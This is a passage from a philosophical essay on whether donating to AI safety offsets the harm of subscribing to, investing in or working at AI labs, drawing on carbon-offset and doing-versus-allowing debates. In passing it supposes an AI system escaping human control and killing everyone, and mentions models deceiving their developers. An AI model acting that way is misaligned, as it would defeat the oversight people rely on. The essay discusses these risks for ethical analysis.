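But people fear the danger, not the capability itself, and it may be possible to reduce the danger without removing the capability. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan, 2021) describes a well that contains 100 milligrams of poison. Someone adds another 10 milligrams, along with an enzyme that neutralises at least 10 milligrams. Deigan thinks this is permissible even though no one has removed any poison. Some safety donations may work like the enzyme, while others are closer to paying Ned.

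| Donation | Nearest equivalent on the river | Credit under the Attributional Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against AI systems that others release | Running the extractor | Yes |
| Alignment research | Adding an enzyme, or giving other boaters cleaner engines | Disputed |
| Advocacy and regulation | Getting the council to keep Ned off the river | Only for limits on the contributor's own lab |
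| Paying another customer to cancel | Paying Ned to stay at home | No |

Defensive work includes fixing flaws in software before AI agents can exploit them and preparing for a pandemic that someone might start with a chatbot's help. It makes the results of AI labs' work less harmful without stopping any lab from doing what it planned, just as the extractor removes toxin that other boaters have already released.

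Alignment research is harder to classify because it resembles both the enzyme and forestalling. Suppose the subscriber's donation pays for a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, and the researchers publish it. Every lab can use it, including the one she pays, so it seems to lower the danger from everyone's systems at once, like the enzyme. But Berkey describes paying to give other people cleaner cooking stoves as a typical case of forestalling. Those people go on cooking but emit less carbon dioxide. Similarly, a rival lab that adopts a safer training method still builds models, but less dangerous ones. If a donor gets no credit for the stoves, she should probably get none for what the method does at rival labs.

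She can still claim credit for what the method does at the lab she supports, since that is like fitting a filter to her own boat, and she can claim credit if the research makes models safer after other labs have released them. But if she pays one of five equally dangerous labs and all five adopt a safer training method, only about a fifth of the benefit comes from her own lab. If Barry and Cullity would treat the benefit at the other four like the stoves, she needs to avert about five times as much danger as she would if all of it counted. Under Berkey's rule, however, once she is spending enough, the benefit at the other four labs is a reason to choose this research.

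Advocacy and regulation mostly work by restraining labs. Under the Attributional Baseline, it makes no difference whether Meg paid Ned to stay at home or persuaded the council to ban him. Either way, she can't take his place on the river and claim credit for his absence. A law that slows every lab also slows the one the contributor supports, and she can claim credit for slowing that lab, but she could reduce its income more directly by cancelling her subscription.

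Most of Ladish's donation to MIRI and GovAI probably falls under advocacy and regulation, so he would get little credit for it under Barry and Cullity's theory. He could get some under Berkey's, provided that he spent at least what it would cost to remove the danger he added and that these were the best uses of the money.

Paying another customer to cancel, which seemed to be the subscriber's closest equivalent to an egg certificate, is almost exactly what Meg does when she pays Ned. So the offset that best matches the contribution is the one that most clearly fails the Attributional Baseline. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to prefer Chappell's view, or to doubt that forestalling is always a poor excuse.

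### One river or several?

Stefánsson objected that carbon offsets put some people in more danger and others in less, as Greg does. This objection is weaker against a safety donation, because an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would kill both the people hoping for a cure and those hoping for a delay. If the subscription raises the chance of that disaster and the donation lowers it, both affect the same eight billion people. This favours the *ex ante* defence, which requires only that nobody's prospects are worse than before.

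It also weakens the objection about different victims. In Elson's example, the offset traveller causes a tornado to hit Jessica instead of Sumaiya. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, nobody dies in somebody else's place. The objection still applies to smaller disasters, such as an attack that shuts down one country's hospitals, because a contribution and a donation could change which country suffers. But the contributor can't know beforehand which country that will be, so the two together need not worsen anyone's prospects.

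Deigan would also ask whether the contribution and the donation affect the same harm. He imagines a villain's machine that is about to give someone a painful zap. The more weight there is on a scale, the more the zap will hurt. Deigan thinks a bystander may put a red one-pound weight on the scale if she takes a blue one-pound weight off, since both actions affect the same zap and together make it no worse. But he thinks it would be wrong for her to stop the villain's zap and then zap the victim herself at the same voltage. The victim would suffer just as much as in the first case, but the bystander would have replaced the villain's harm with one of her own.

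A contributor who pays for alignment research may be like the bystander with the two weights if all the labs are making the same disaster more likely, as they plausibly are if they copy one another's methods and push one another to go faster. But if each lab might cause a disaster of its own, making a rival safer while helping one's own lab grow more dangerous is more like replacing the villain's zap. The comparison isn't exact, because Deigan's account covers a harm that will happen anyway and varies only in severity, whereas a contributor mainly changes how likely a disaster is.

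Even with one river, Meg has to run her extractor at the right time. Barry and Cullity could dismiss a one-year delay in carbon offsetting because they assumed the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. The dangerous period for AI could be far shorter. Suppose a subscription payment adds equally to the danger in each of the next two years, and the research funded by the donation takes a year to have any effect. If the donation then fully offsets the danger added in the second year, it cancels half the total. If the disaster comes in the first year, the donation doesn't protect anyone. The subscriber can reduce this problem by donating well before she subscribes.

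Barry and Cullity also measure risk by the evidence that a person can reasonably be expected to have. Someone who fires a gun recklessly in a crowded street can't defend himself by showing that, given the gun's angle, the bullet was never going to hit anyone. Similarly, a donor can't offset a risk just by feeling confident in a charity, even if its work later turns out to be valuable. But if she donates to a project on good evidence that it will help, she has lowered the risk in their sense even if the project fails.

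### Harms that alignment doesn't reduce

AI can harm people without escaping anyone's control. A translator may lose her living to a model that works exactly as its developers intended. A ruler who wants to watch his opponents may find a model more useful if it reliably follows instructions. Research on training models to refuse dangerous requests reduces some misuse, but most alignment grants do little about job losses, misuse by people who control a model themselves, or the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Someone who brings these harms forward by speeding up AI development doesn't cancel them by reducing the chance of an AI takeover.

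Still, the translator is better placed than the people downstream of Greg's boat, because the donation also lowers her own risk of dying in a takeover. If only her overall prospects matter, a large enough cut in that risk could make up for losing her work sooner. Deigan would reject this trade. Suppose one scale set the strength of the zap and another its length. He thinks it would be wrong to move weights from one to the other without the victim's consent, making the zap weaker but longer, even if it were no worse overall. Losing one's job and dying in a takeover have much less in common than the strength and length of a single zap.

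A contributor could instead split her donation among several causes, such as retraining for people who lose their jobs, defences against engineered viruses and campaigns against the concentration of power. Retraining mostly compensates people after they have been harmed, and it may not reach the translator. Campaigns against concentrated power work mainly by restraining others, so they would earn little credit under the Attributional Baseline.

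### What did the contributor already owe?

The business opportunity case shows that people can't offset a risk by doing something they already had to do. If an AI lab pays an alignment researcher to make its models safer, she can't count that work as an offset for helping the lab raise money. Similarly, someone who promised last year to donate to AI safety can't use that donation to offset an AI subscription she takes out today.

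The case is less obvious for an investor who already owed a tenth of her wealth to good causes. Barry and Cullity's Moralized Baseline includes duties to reduce the risk to the people in question, whereas she could have fulfilled her duty to give by buying malaria nets. But if she would have given the tenth to AI safety even without her shares in the lab, those people would have had the same protection without the extra danger, so it would be odd to give her credit for the donation.

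Hill argues in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting* that this baseline rules out far more than Barry and Cullity think. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired. You shoot recklessly near a crowd to see how the gun works, and you leave the switch on just long enough to save one person for each person you kill. Your shooting is clearly wrong, and you can't claim credit for the people you saved, because flipping the switch required no sacrifice and you should have done it anyway. Meg can also run her extractor just by flipping a switch, so she too had a duty to run it and gets no credit. Hill concludes that Barry and Cullity must either condemn Meg or excuse the shooter.

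A referee suggested avoiding this problem by saying that the shooter's offence was failing to reduce a risk rather than imposing one. Hill replies that someone could say the same about the business opportunity and about paying Ned, so those cases would no longer support Barry and Cullity's theory.

Safety donations aren't free, so a contributor can resist Hill's conclusion more easily than Meg can. Few people think everyone has a duty to give $20 a month to AI safety. But Hill's argument gets stronger as the donation needed gets smaller. If a few cents could avert as much danger as a year's subscription adds, a subscriber should probably have given that much already, and in that case she can't use the donation to excuse her subscription.

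Hill also thinks offsets are the wrong thing to look at. He considers his own lifetime emissions permissible without offsets, because they do comparatively little harm and avoiding them would mean giving up much of what matters to him. By contrast, each boat trip on Meg's river causes one expected death for a little fun that the boater could easily have had elsewhere. By Hill's standard, the engineer should ask how much he would lose by changing jobs and how much danger his work adds. The subscriber adds much less danger, but may also lose much less by cancelling.

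### If everyone paid

Berkey argues that a passenger who offsets a holiday flight should pay what removing the carbon would cost if everyone offset their luxury emissions. He expects this to be much higher than today's price, though he admits it is hard to estimate, partly because people would also emit less if they had to pay. His reasoning is that if it is wrong to take a holiday flight without offsetting it, most passengers are acting wrongly. Because so few of them buy offsets, the cheapest ways to absorb carbon are still available to those who do. A passenger who pays today's low price is therefore taking advantage of everyone else's wrongdoing, much as Meg would be if she bought off Ned for $50.

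The same could be true of AI safety. Suppose the best projects can remove the danger from one subscription for $20 a month, but there are only enough of them for one subscriber in a hundred. For everyone else, removing it costs $200 a month. A subscriber who pays $20 then offsets her contribution only because the other 99 haven't offset theirs. Berkey would ask her to pay closer to $200. As with flights, this follows only if it is wrong to contribute without offsetting.

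However, safety research may not get more expensive the way tree planting does. Cheap land for trees runs out, whereas a larger research field could train more people and share better tools, which would make each further project cheaper. One discovery could also make many labs' models safer at no extra cost. The price with everyone paying could then be lower than it is now, and Berkey's argument would no longer require contributors to pay more than today's price.

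## Does causing a risk count for more than reducing one?

Berkey would ask a contributor to pay enough to remove as much danger as she adds. Even that may be too little, because many people believe the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to protect someone from harm. If they are right, a subscriber who removes as much danger as she adds still hasn't fully offset her contribution.

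### Two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot defends this belief with two cases. In both, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide. In Rescue I, you hear of one person in danger elsewhere, but if you help him, you will be too late to save the five. In Rescue II, one person is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. The choice in each case is between one death and five, yet most people think you may leave the one person to die in Rescue I but may not run him over in Rescue II.

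Foot explains the difference by asking who started or sustained the sequence of events that leads to the death. In Rescue I, the man dies of whatever already threatened him, while in Rescue II he is in no danger until you drive at him. Driving over him violates his right to be left alone, which is usually harder to justify than withholding help.

Her distinction applies even when the harm is unintended. She thinks it would be wrong to make a substance that would save many people if making it exposed one person to deadly fumes, even as a side effect. So contributors who hope AI will cure diseases can't dismiss its dangers just because nobody intends them.

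James Rachels, another philosopher, denies that the distinction matters. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argues that our duty not to let people die is as strong as our duty not to kill them. Foot replies that Jones did something as bad as killing because he had a special duty of care towards a child. In her view, it doesn't follow that letting someone die is always as hard to justify as killing.

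The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's reply that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, rather than how bad an unjustified act is. The police can enter your home for reasons that wouldn't justify a neighbour in doing so, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Offsetting is also about justification, since the contributor wants to know how much good would make her contribution permissible.

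Donating, though, is an act that helps people, not a case of allowing something to happen. Shelly Kagan pointed out that driving over the man in Rescue II also actively helps the five. To explain why it is wrong, one has to claim that the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to *benefit* them, as well as stronger than the reason not to let harm happen. This claim, which MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) call the Harm Benefit Asymmetry in *The Paralysis Argument*, is the one that poses a problem for offsets.

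### Whose body is it?

Quinn defended the stronger protection against harm on the grounds that your body is your own. If other people were allowed to kill the man on the road whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own life, and his body would seem to belong to the community.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why the protection should be against harm in particular. One could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap with cases in which a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who has to get to hospital:

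- A boulder is rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but he drives on, and the boulder kills Victor.
- A boulder is blocking the road. Bob pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

In the second case, a chain of events leads from Bob's push to Victor's body, so Bob has intruded on something that belongs to Victor. In the first case, Bob only fails to provide a barrier. Woollard argues that nothing, not even your own body, is really yours unless moral rules protect it from such intrusions.

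Kagan doubts that anyone can draw the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a way that both fits our judgements and matters morally. One might say that you do harm if the harm would not have happened had you never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kagan's case of a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, the new king. The king refuses, and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, so the king counts as doing harm, but he clearly let the prince die rather than killed him. One might instead ask whether the harm would have happened if you had acted differently, but then every failure to rescue someone counts as doing harm.

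Woollard avoids these tests by asking whether the agent's behaviour is part of the chain that leads to the harm. Her account relies on a distinction between positive facts, such as a boulder rolling, and negative ones, such as the absence of a wall. A sceptic could ask why this distinction should matter so much. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raises a simpler doubt in a passage quoted on the quotation page *doing and allowing*. If you let two people die rather than kill one, an extra life is lost, and he finds it hard to believe that how you act on one occasion matters more than all the good in that life.

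Frances Kamm has a good argument that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and you could turn it onto a track with five others. If killing were no harder to justify, it wouldn't matter whether you turned the trolley, but you clearly shouldn't. Turning it is much like harming some people and buying an offset that helps the same number of others.

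### How large would the donation have to be?

Suppose the reason not to cause a harm is *k* times as strong as the reason to prevent an equal one. The donation then has to satisfy

*b* ≥ *k* × *h*,

where *h* is still the expected harm the contributor adds and *b* the expected harm her donation averts. In the first section's example, *h* was a thousandth of a death. Suppose, for illustration, that every $20 she gives to AI safety averts a thousandth of a death.

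| How much more harming counts | Expected deaths she must avert | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| No more (*k* = 1) | 0.001 | $20 |
| Ten times more (*k* = 10) | 0.01 | $200 |
| A constraint that gives way at 1,000 to 1 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Without limit | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

In this debate, a constraint is a rule against harming people that holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm. Many philosophers who accept constraints think each one has a threshold, an amount of good large enough to override it. For example, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, states that it is permissible to kill one person to save billions. But thresholds usually apply to cases where the harm is the only way to do the good. The subscriber could give $20,000 and also cancel her subscription, so the third row of the table may be too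 generous to her.

Nobody knows how to measure *k*. Kamm's trolley suggests it is more than 1 when the harm and the benefit go to different people, but doesn't show whether it is 1.1 or 10. A contributor who gives equal credence to 1 and 10 could use the average, 5.5, and donate $110. If she gives any credence to the bottom row, however, the average is infinite.

There may also be no single value of *k*. Kagan objects to the assumption that a morally relevant factor must make the same difference in every case, and he questions why the factors in a case should add up. If they interact, *k* might be close to 1 in the bathtub case and very large in the road case.

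Constraints are harder to apply when the harm is unlikely. The contributor might want to ignore any chance of harm below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. MacAskill and Mogensen test this idea with a button that gives you a small benefit but might kill someone, with a probability just below the cut-off. If you then learn that it might kill a million people instead, with the same probability, you ought to reconsider pressing it, so a fixed cut-off can't be right.

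They follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in multiplying the moral weight of each possible outcome by its probability, as the formula above does. An infinite weight multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, so under this method the bottom row of the table is as absurd as a ban on imposing any risk at all. Someone who judges risks this way needs a finite *k*, however large.

### How close is each contributor to the harm?

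If *k* is high only for people who do harm, it matters whether a contributor does any. The engineer writes code used to train the model, but that code leads to a disaster only if managers release the model and then either the model or someone misusing it causes one. The investor's money has an effect only after managers decide how to spend it and engineers build something with it. The subscriber is even further removed from any harm, because her $20 changes what anyone builds only if it first affects what managers or investors expect to earn.

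Philosophers disagree about how much other people's choices matter. Woollard notes that we don't usually say someone has done harm if the harm came about wholly through another person's independent will. Quinn suggested an exception for harms that are remote from what we do and more directly due to somebody else's wrongdoing. A subscriber who relies on that exception has to say that the lab they pay is acting wrongly, which is an awkward position.

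MacAskill and Mogensen reject the excuse. They imagine that a brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from you to murder civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. You should still refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing. Foot similarly writes that having someone killed isn't strictly killing him but "seems just the same morally speaking". But the dictator intends to kill and you know it, whereas the lab's managers hope nobody will die. So the example shows that other people's choices don't always excuse a contributor, but it leaves open whether they sometimes do.

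An AI system's own behaviour is a weaker excuse. Quinn imagines that you are on a train and notice someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because it is taking you where you want to go. He thinks the train's movement then counts as your own action, so you kill that person. By the same reasoning, managers who keep a dangerous model running because it is useful can't put all the blame on the model.

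Acceleration may also do harm by taking away a protection. If time lets researchers and governments prepare, shortening it is like removing a safety net that somebody is still putting up. Philosophers call this enabling harm, which means removing a barrier that would have stopped it. (In everyday speech, the arms dealer is an enabler too, but he supplies a weapon rather than removing a barrier.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views of such cases:

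- Foot counts enabling as a way of allowing harm.
- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it in between. They think people should bear greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater costs still to avoid doing it.
- For McMahan, it depends partly on who provided the barrier. A firefighter who moves his own net to catch five other people allows the first person to die, whereas an enemy who removes the net does harm.

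McMahan contrasts a firefighter who moves a safety net he set up himself with an enemy who removes a net set up by someone else. On his view, people who contribute to faster AI development are closer to the enemy, though without the malice, because they didn't provide the protections that researchers and governments are preparing. On Foot's view, their contribution is less serious, but only if the danger was coming anyway. Someone who helps to build the dangerous system is also helping to create the danger.

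A contributor who doesn't do harm herself can still be complicit in it, like the driver of a getaway car, even if somebody else would have taken her place. Being replaceable doesn't excuse people who do the harm themselves either. In an example of Howard-Snyder's, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the man, and Hans's availability doesn't make the killing any less wrong. The engineer's work is nothing like torture, but the fact that someone else would have written the code doesn't mean that he merely allowed a harm.

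The engineer therefore probably faces the highest *k* and the subscriber the lowest, with the investor somewhere in between. The engineer usually adds more danger as well, and *k* multiplies it. Suppose he adds 100 times as much expected harm as the subscriber, and *k* is 10 for him and 2 for her. His donation then has to avert 500 times as much harm as hers.

### Harm already under way

If the engineer has already worked at the lab for years when he thinks about donating, he can't take back his contribution, but he may be able to stop it from hurting anyone. Jason Hanna argues that if you poisoned someone's teapot this morning, you must warn him before he drinks from it this afternoon, even if you could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Yet you may not run someone over to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Stopping your own earlier act from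 killing someone seems to matter more than an ordinary rescue, but less than not killing anyone now.

Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that climate change has a similar structure, since people can still limit the harm their past emissions will do. The same is true of an engineer who has left a lab but can pay someone to fix a flaw in a model he helped to build. He has a stronger reason to make that donation than one that protects people equally well from a danger he had nothing to do with. It may also count for more as an offset. If it stops his own work from harming anyone, it prevents harm rather than aiding somebody else, and leaves no harm to multiply by *k*.

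### When the same people bear both risks

The man on the road in Rescue II gets nothing in return for his death. By contrast, a safety donation may lower the same people's risk by as much as a subscription raises it, so the subscriber isn't sacrificing one person for another. Counting the increase ten times and the reduction once then seems odd. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh takes a similar view of harm in general, holding that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when nobody's risk goes up. If the payment and the donation count as one course of action, *k* is 1 and an equal donation is enough.

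One reply is that a person may object to being put at risk at all. Quinn and Woollard base the protection against harm on people's authority over what is theirs, not only on how well off they end up. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and returns it with a fuller tank, you are no poorer, but he still had no right to take it. Someone could likewise object that the contributor had no right to risk her life, even if the donation brought her risk back down to what it was before.

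MacAskill and Mogensen support this reply with a case they adapt from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying a computer-controlled ambulance. When it is rushing patients to hospital, the computer will not let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths on board than it would prevent on the road. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or to be in the road, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

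Their verdict is plausible, but ordinary ambulances also speed and sometimes hit pedestrians. Towns accept this because fast ambulances make everyone safer. The computer-controlled ambulance may seem worse because it is certain to run over a particular person when it could have stopped. The subscriber is more like the driver of an ordinary ambulance, since she adds a small risk and hopes it harms no one. But unlike the driver, who has to speed to save the patient, she could donate without subscribing. People who bear the risk can reasonably complain that it was unnecessary, even if they are no worse off overall.

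### If almost everything harms someone

MacAskill and Mogensen mainly argue that a strong constraint on doing harm would forbid almost everything people do, and their first example is a trip to buy milk. They call this the paralysis argument.

Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will grow up, delay other people and change which children they have. Eventually, some of the people who exist because of your trip will cause fatal car accidents, and some of the people who would have existed without it would have caused others. Over the centuries, the trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths. John and colleagues made a similar point about storms, but MacAskill and Mogensen base their argument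 on births and consider chaos theory a distraction.

"The Paralysis Argument" compares a trip to buy milk to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. You get $1 for rolling them, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. According to the paper, anyone who accepts the usual constraints against doing harm must refuse to roll, because neither the dollar nor a chance of saving someone makes up for an equal chance of killing someone. Buying milk is much the same gamble, because the trip could indirectly save or kill someone, and you get groceries instead of the dollar.

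The deaths you prevent can cancel the deaths you cause only if the benefits you bring about also get extra weight, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that they don't. If you have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five, you should clearly let the five be saved, so a benefit doesn't count for more because you bring it about yourself. Harms you cause then count for more than harms you allow, while benefits count the same either way, so the safest course is to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend this, because they think a theory with such an absurd result must be wrong somewhere.

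This gives the offsetter a reason to reject the bottom row of the table. If a ban on causing harm would stop people from buying milk, it needs revising. Unruh's revision, which applies the constraint to actions that raise somebody's risk, would permit the trip to the supermarket. It would also permit a contribution to faster AI development if the donation fully offsets the added risk to each person.

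But the shopper has no reason to think that her trip will kill more people than it saves, whereas the subscriber believes her payment makes a disaster more likely, or she wouldn't be looking for an offset. Since the payment alone raises people's risk, she can use Unruh's revision only if she may count the payment and the donation together, and the paralysis argument gives her no reason to think she may.

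MacAskill and Mogensen instead prefer to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction, though they admit that this is extremely demanding. This view would permit donating to AI safety, and perhaps taking a job to make a lab safer, but not buying an AI subscription for help with emails, whatever the subscriber gave to charity.

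## Does it matter if the lab's own money pays for the donation?

The subscriber can donate whether or not she subscribes, so the people she endangers can complain that she could have protected them without endangering them first. The engineer may have an answer to this complaint, because he donates out of his salary, and the lab wouldn't pay him that salary if he didn't do the work.

### Why separate donations fail

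John and colleagues develop the complaint for theories that judge an act by its results. Under a maximising theory, Nikita's flight is wrong whether or not she pays for the trees, because she could pay for them and stay at home.

A satisficing theory is less demanding and permits any act whose results are good enough. John and colleagues argue that whether this includes a flight with an offset depends on what "good enough" means. If it means that the world stays above some fixed level of goodness, then in a very happy world the theory permits Marvin to burn down a house with a family inside, which is absurd. If it means "not much worse than your other options", the offset doesn't help. Suppose the flight makes the world 10 units worse and planting trees makes it 10 units better. Flying is 10 units worse than staying at home, whether you plant the trees in both cases or in neither. So if that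 shortfall is too much without the trees, it is also too much with them.

This reasoning assumes that you can afford the good act without the harmful one. John and colleagues mention an exception, a business trip that earns the traveller the money for an offset they couldn't otherwise afford. The traveller then has to choose both the harm and the benefit, or neither. John and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and probably count as choosing the lesser evil rather than offsetting.

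The engineer may not care what his choice is called, since choosing a lesser evil is permissible and he only wants to know whether he may keep his job. But he can defend keeping it as the lesser evil only if the good he does depends on the harm.

### How much of the gift depends on the job?

Suppose the lab pays the engineer $400,000 a year after tax, a job elsewhere would pay $150,000, and he needs $100,000 to live on. He donates a tenth of his lab salary, or $40,000. In the other job he could afford to donate $50,000. The lab's money pays for his gift, but he could give as much without it, so his position is no better than the subscriber's.

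If he gives $200,000 instead, he could have given $50,000 of it anyway, and only the other $150,000 depends on the lab. Let *G* be what he gives while working at the lab, *G*₀ the most he could give without working there, and *b*(*x*) the expected harm that a gift of *x* averts. The package leaves the world no worse than his best alternative when

*b*(*G*) − *b*(*G*₀) ≥ *h*.

This is harder to satisfy than *b* ≥ *h*, because he gets no credit for the first $50,000. It gets harder still as his other options improve. If a trading firm would pay him $350,000 for work that endangers nobody, he could give $250,000 from that salary, so none of his $200,000 would depend on the lab. He might also do more good as a safety researcher on a modest salary than by donating.

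A maximising consequentialist would still criticise an engineer who gives $200,000 and spends the remaining $100,000 on himself. However, this criticism is about how he spends his money, and he could answer it by giving more, without changing jobs.

Non-consequentialists may reject the package even when it averts more harm than it causes. Foot's deadly fumes case is an example, since making the same substance produces both the good and the harm. If harming counts *k* times as much as helping, the part of the gift that depends on the job has to avert *k* × *h*. The package argument answers the complaint that the harm was unnecessary, but someone who bears the risk can still object to being endangered for other people's protection. The engineer can answer that objection better if his gift also protects that person.

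### What would he do otherwise?

So far, the comparison has been with what the engineer *could* give in another job. Actualists, whose view Foerster used to explain when offsets might work, say he should ask what he *would* give there.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the view attractive with the case of Professor Procrastinate. He is the best person to review a book, and he could accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting off the review and never write it. Actualists say he should decline, so that somebody else reviews the book. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do.

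The same disagreement arises over the engineer's job. To set the package argument aside, suppose he could afford the same gift in either job. Working at the lab adds two units of danger, and the gift removes three.

| What he does | Danger added | Danger removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works elsewhere and gives | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Works at the lab and gives | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Works elsewhere and gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
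| Works at the lab and gives nothing | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A possibilist says that he should work elsewhere and give. But suppose he knows that he is miserly, and that only guilt about the lab would make him donate. An actualist then compares what he would really do in each job. He would give if he worked at the lab, for a net benefit of 1, and give nothing if he worked elsewhere, for a net benefit of 0, so the actualist favors the lab job. John and colleagues note that an actualist consequentialist can accept every kind of offset on these grounds, including one that helps different people in a different way.

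Critics of actualism find this far too convenient, because the miser's fault makes it permissible for him to do what would be wrong for a more generous person. In the example, actualism implies that the miser ought to take the lab job, since it is the better of the two things he would do. It also implies that a generous colleague with the same skills and salary, who would give in either job, acts wrongly by taking it.

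Actualism can also count against an engineer taking the job. If he would get used to the salary and let his donations lapse, the last row of the table describes what he would do, and he shouldn't take the job, however much he could give. If he isn't sure whether he would keep giving at the lab, and he would give nothing elsewhere, the job does more good than harm in expectation when 3*p* − 2 > 0, where *p* is the chance that he would keep giving. He therefore has to be more than two-thirds confident that he would, and he may overestimate that chance because he wants the job.

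He could raise *p* by signing a binding pledge before he starts. But if he can do that, he can probably also sign a binding pledge to give from whatever he earns elsewhere. He can then choose now to work elsewhere and give, and even an actualist will say he should.

### Harmful jobs and good causes

Effective altruists had a version of this debate long before frontier labs paid such salaries. It was about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. MacAskill, its best-known defender, argued that replaceability helps to justify even some morally controversial jobs. Whoever took the job in your place would probably donate much less, so taking it mainly changes where the salary goes.

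If an engineer is easy to replace, *h* is small, but his gift is as large as before. However, a large salary is some evidence that he is hard to replace, and that his work brings dangerous capabilities forward by more than the next candidate's would. A company has little reason to pay an engineer $400,000 if it could easily replace him with a candidate who would accept $150,000. The evidence is imperfect, because rival labs may bid up everyone's pay when good engineers are scarce.

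The replacement's attitude matters as well as her skill. People who want worried staff to stay at the labs argue that the replacements will usually be a little less competent and much less alert to danger. If enough worried staff leave, the labs will have fewer employees who push for caution, disclose problems or report bad practices. On this view, the engineer may do more good through his influence on colleagues than through his donations. People who want worried staff to leave answer that he should compare staying with opposing the lab from outside, and they cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as someone who did more good by quitting.

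MacAskill later took a more cautious line. He and Benjamin Todd, his co-founder at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded that taking a seriously harmful job is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. That doesn't settle the engineer's case, because 80,000 Hours has not treated every job at a frontier lab as seriously harmful. In its 2023 guidance, it said that whether to work at one was a complicated question and that the answer would vary with the person and the role. In 2024, its staff wrote that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

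The main reasons in that guidance were that a careful lab could do a great deal of good, and that people who work at one gain skills, contacts and a reputation they can use later. A critic complained that the charity's job board sent readers straight to the labs' application pages, so that many would never see the warnings. The charity restored some missing links to its guidance and took down an advertisement for a prompt engineer, someone who works out how best to word instructions to a model. The guidance gives little support to an engineer whose only defence is his donations. If what he learns or his influence on the lab justifies his job, it would do so even if he gave nothing.

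### A pledge for lab staff

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed on the forum LessWrong that safety staff at frontier labs sign a pledge not to work on capabilities, to take on a project only if they judged it good on balance, and to resist being swayed by promotion or colleagues' respect. He later added a promise to stay in touch with critics outside the labs. Gao said he had followed roughly these rules for his five years at OpenAI.

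One participant in the discussion suggested a different pledge, in which lab employees would donate enough to safety to offset some or all of the harm from the capabilities they help build. Some participants guessed what share of salary this would take. Others thought the idea was a mistake whatever the share.

One of them objected that this kind of economic thinking is a way of getting around moral obligations. As an extreme comparison, he asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. The person who had suggested the offset pledge replied that few people think capabilities work is anything like murder, and that societies already charge companies for noise and pollution without banning either. But a government sets those charges on behalf of the people affected, and an engineer who sets his own charge and picks who receives it has no such authority.

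Another participant objected that if safety staff work at a lab because they believe in a certain approach to safety, donating to that approach compounds any harm they may be doing instead of offsetting it. The approach might backfire, for instance. Some participants believe this has already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its developers hoped it would make models safer, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and these participants think it sped up the race between labs.

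An employee can't offset their work on a research approach by donating to the same approach. If the approach does more good than harm on average, the work needs no offset, and if it does more harm than good, the donation adds to the harm. But working at a lab could do harm for other reasons, such as by giving the lab a reputation for caution that helps it recruit. A donation to similar research outside the lab could make up for that harm if the research is good.

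The person who made the objection thought some offsetting could work if the donor picks charities that guard against the harm from his own work. A safety researcher could fund a campaign for a pause, or people who check whether his methods backfire. The engineer in this report's example builds capabilities, so a gift to alignment research funds a different kind of work from his own. But his job and his donation still rely on the same assumption if he took the job because he thinks labs can make powerful AI safe in time, and then funds only research that is useless unless they can.

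Another criticism was that a promise to give to "safety causes" does very little. It doesn't stop anyone's standards from slipping, prove to outsiders that the donor is trustworthy, or help him resist pressure at work. If he just wants to do good as he sees it, he can do that without a pledge.

### Burning the money

One participant suggested that lab staff could better resist pressure if they pledged to "burn" nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 by giving it to a random, ineffective charity. If they gave it to organisations they admired, they would still have a motive to keep earning and to do whatever the company asked. Investors who plan to spend their returns on safety have the same motive.

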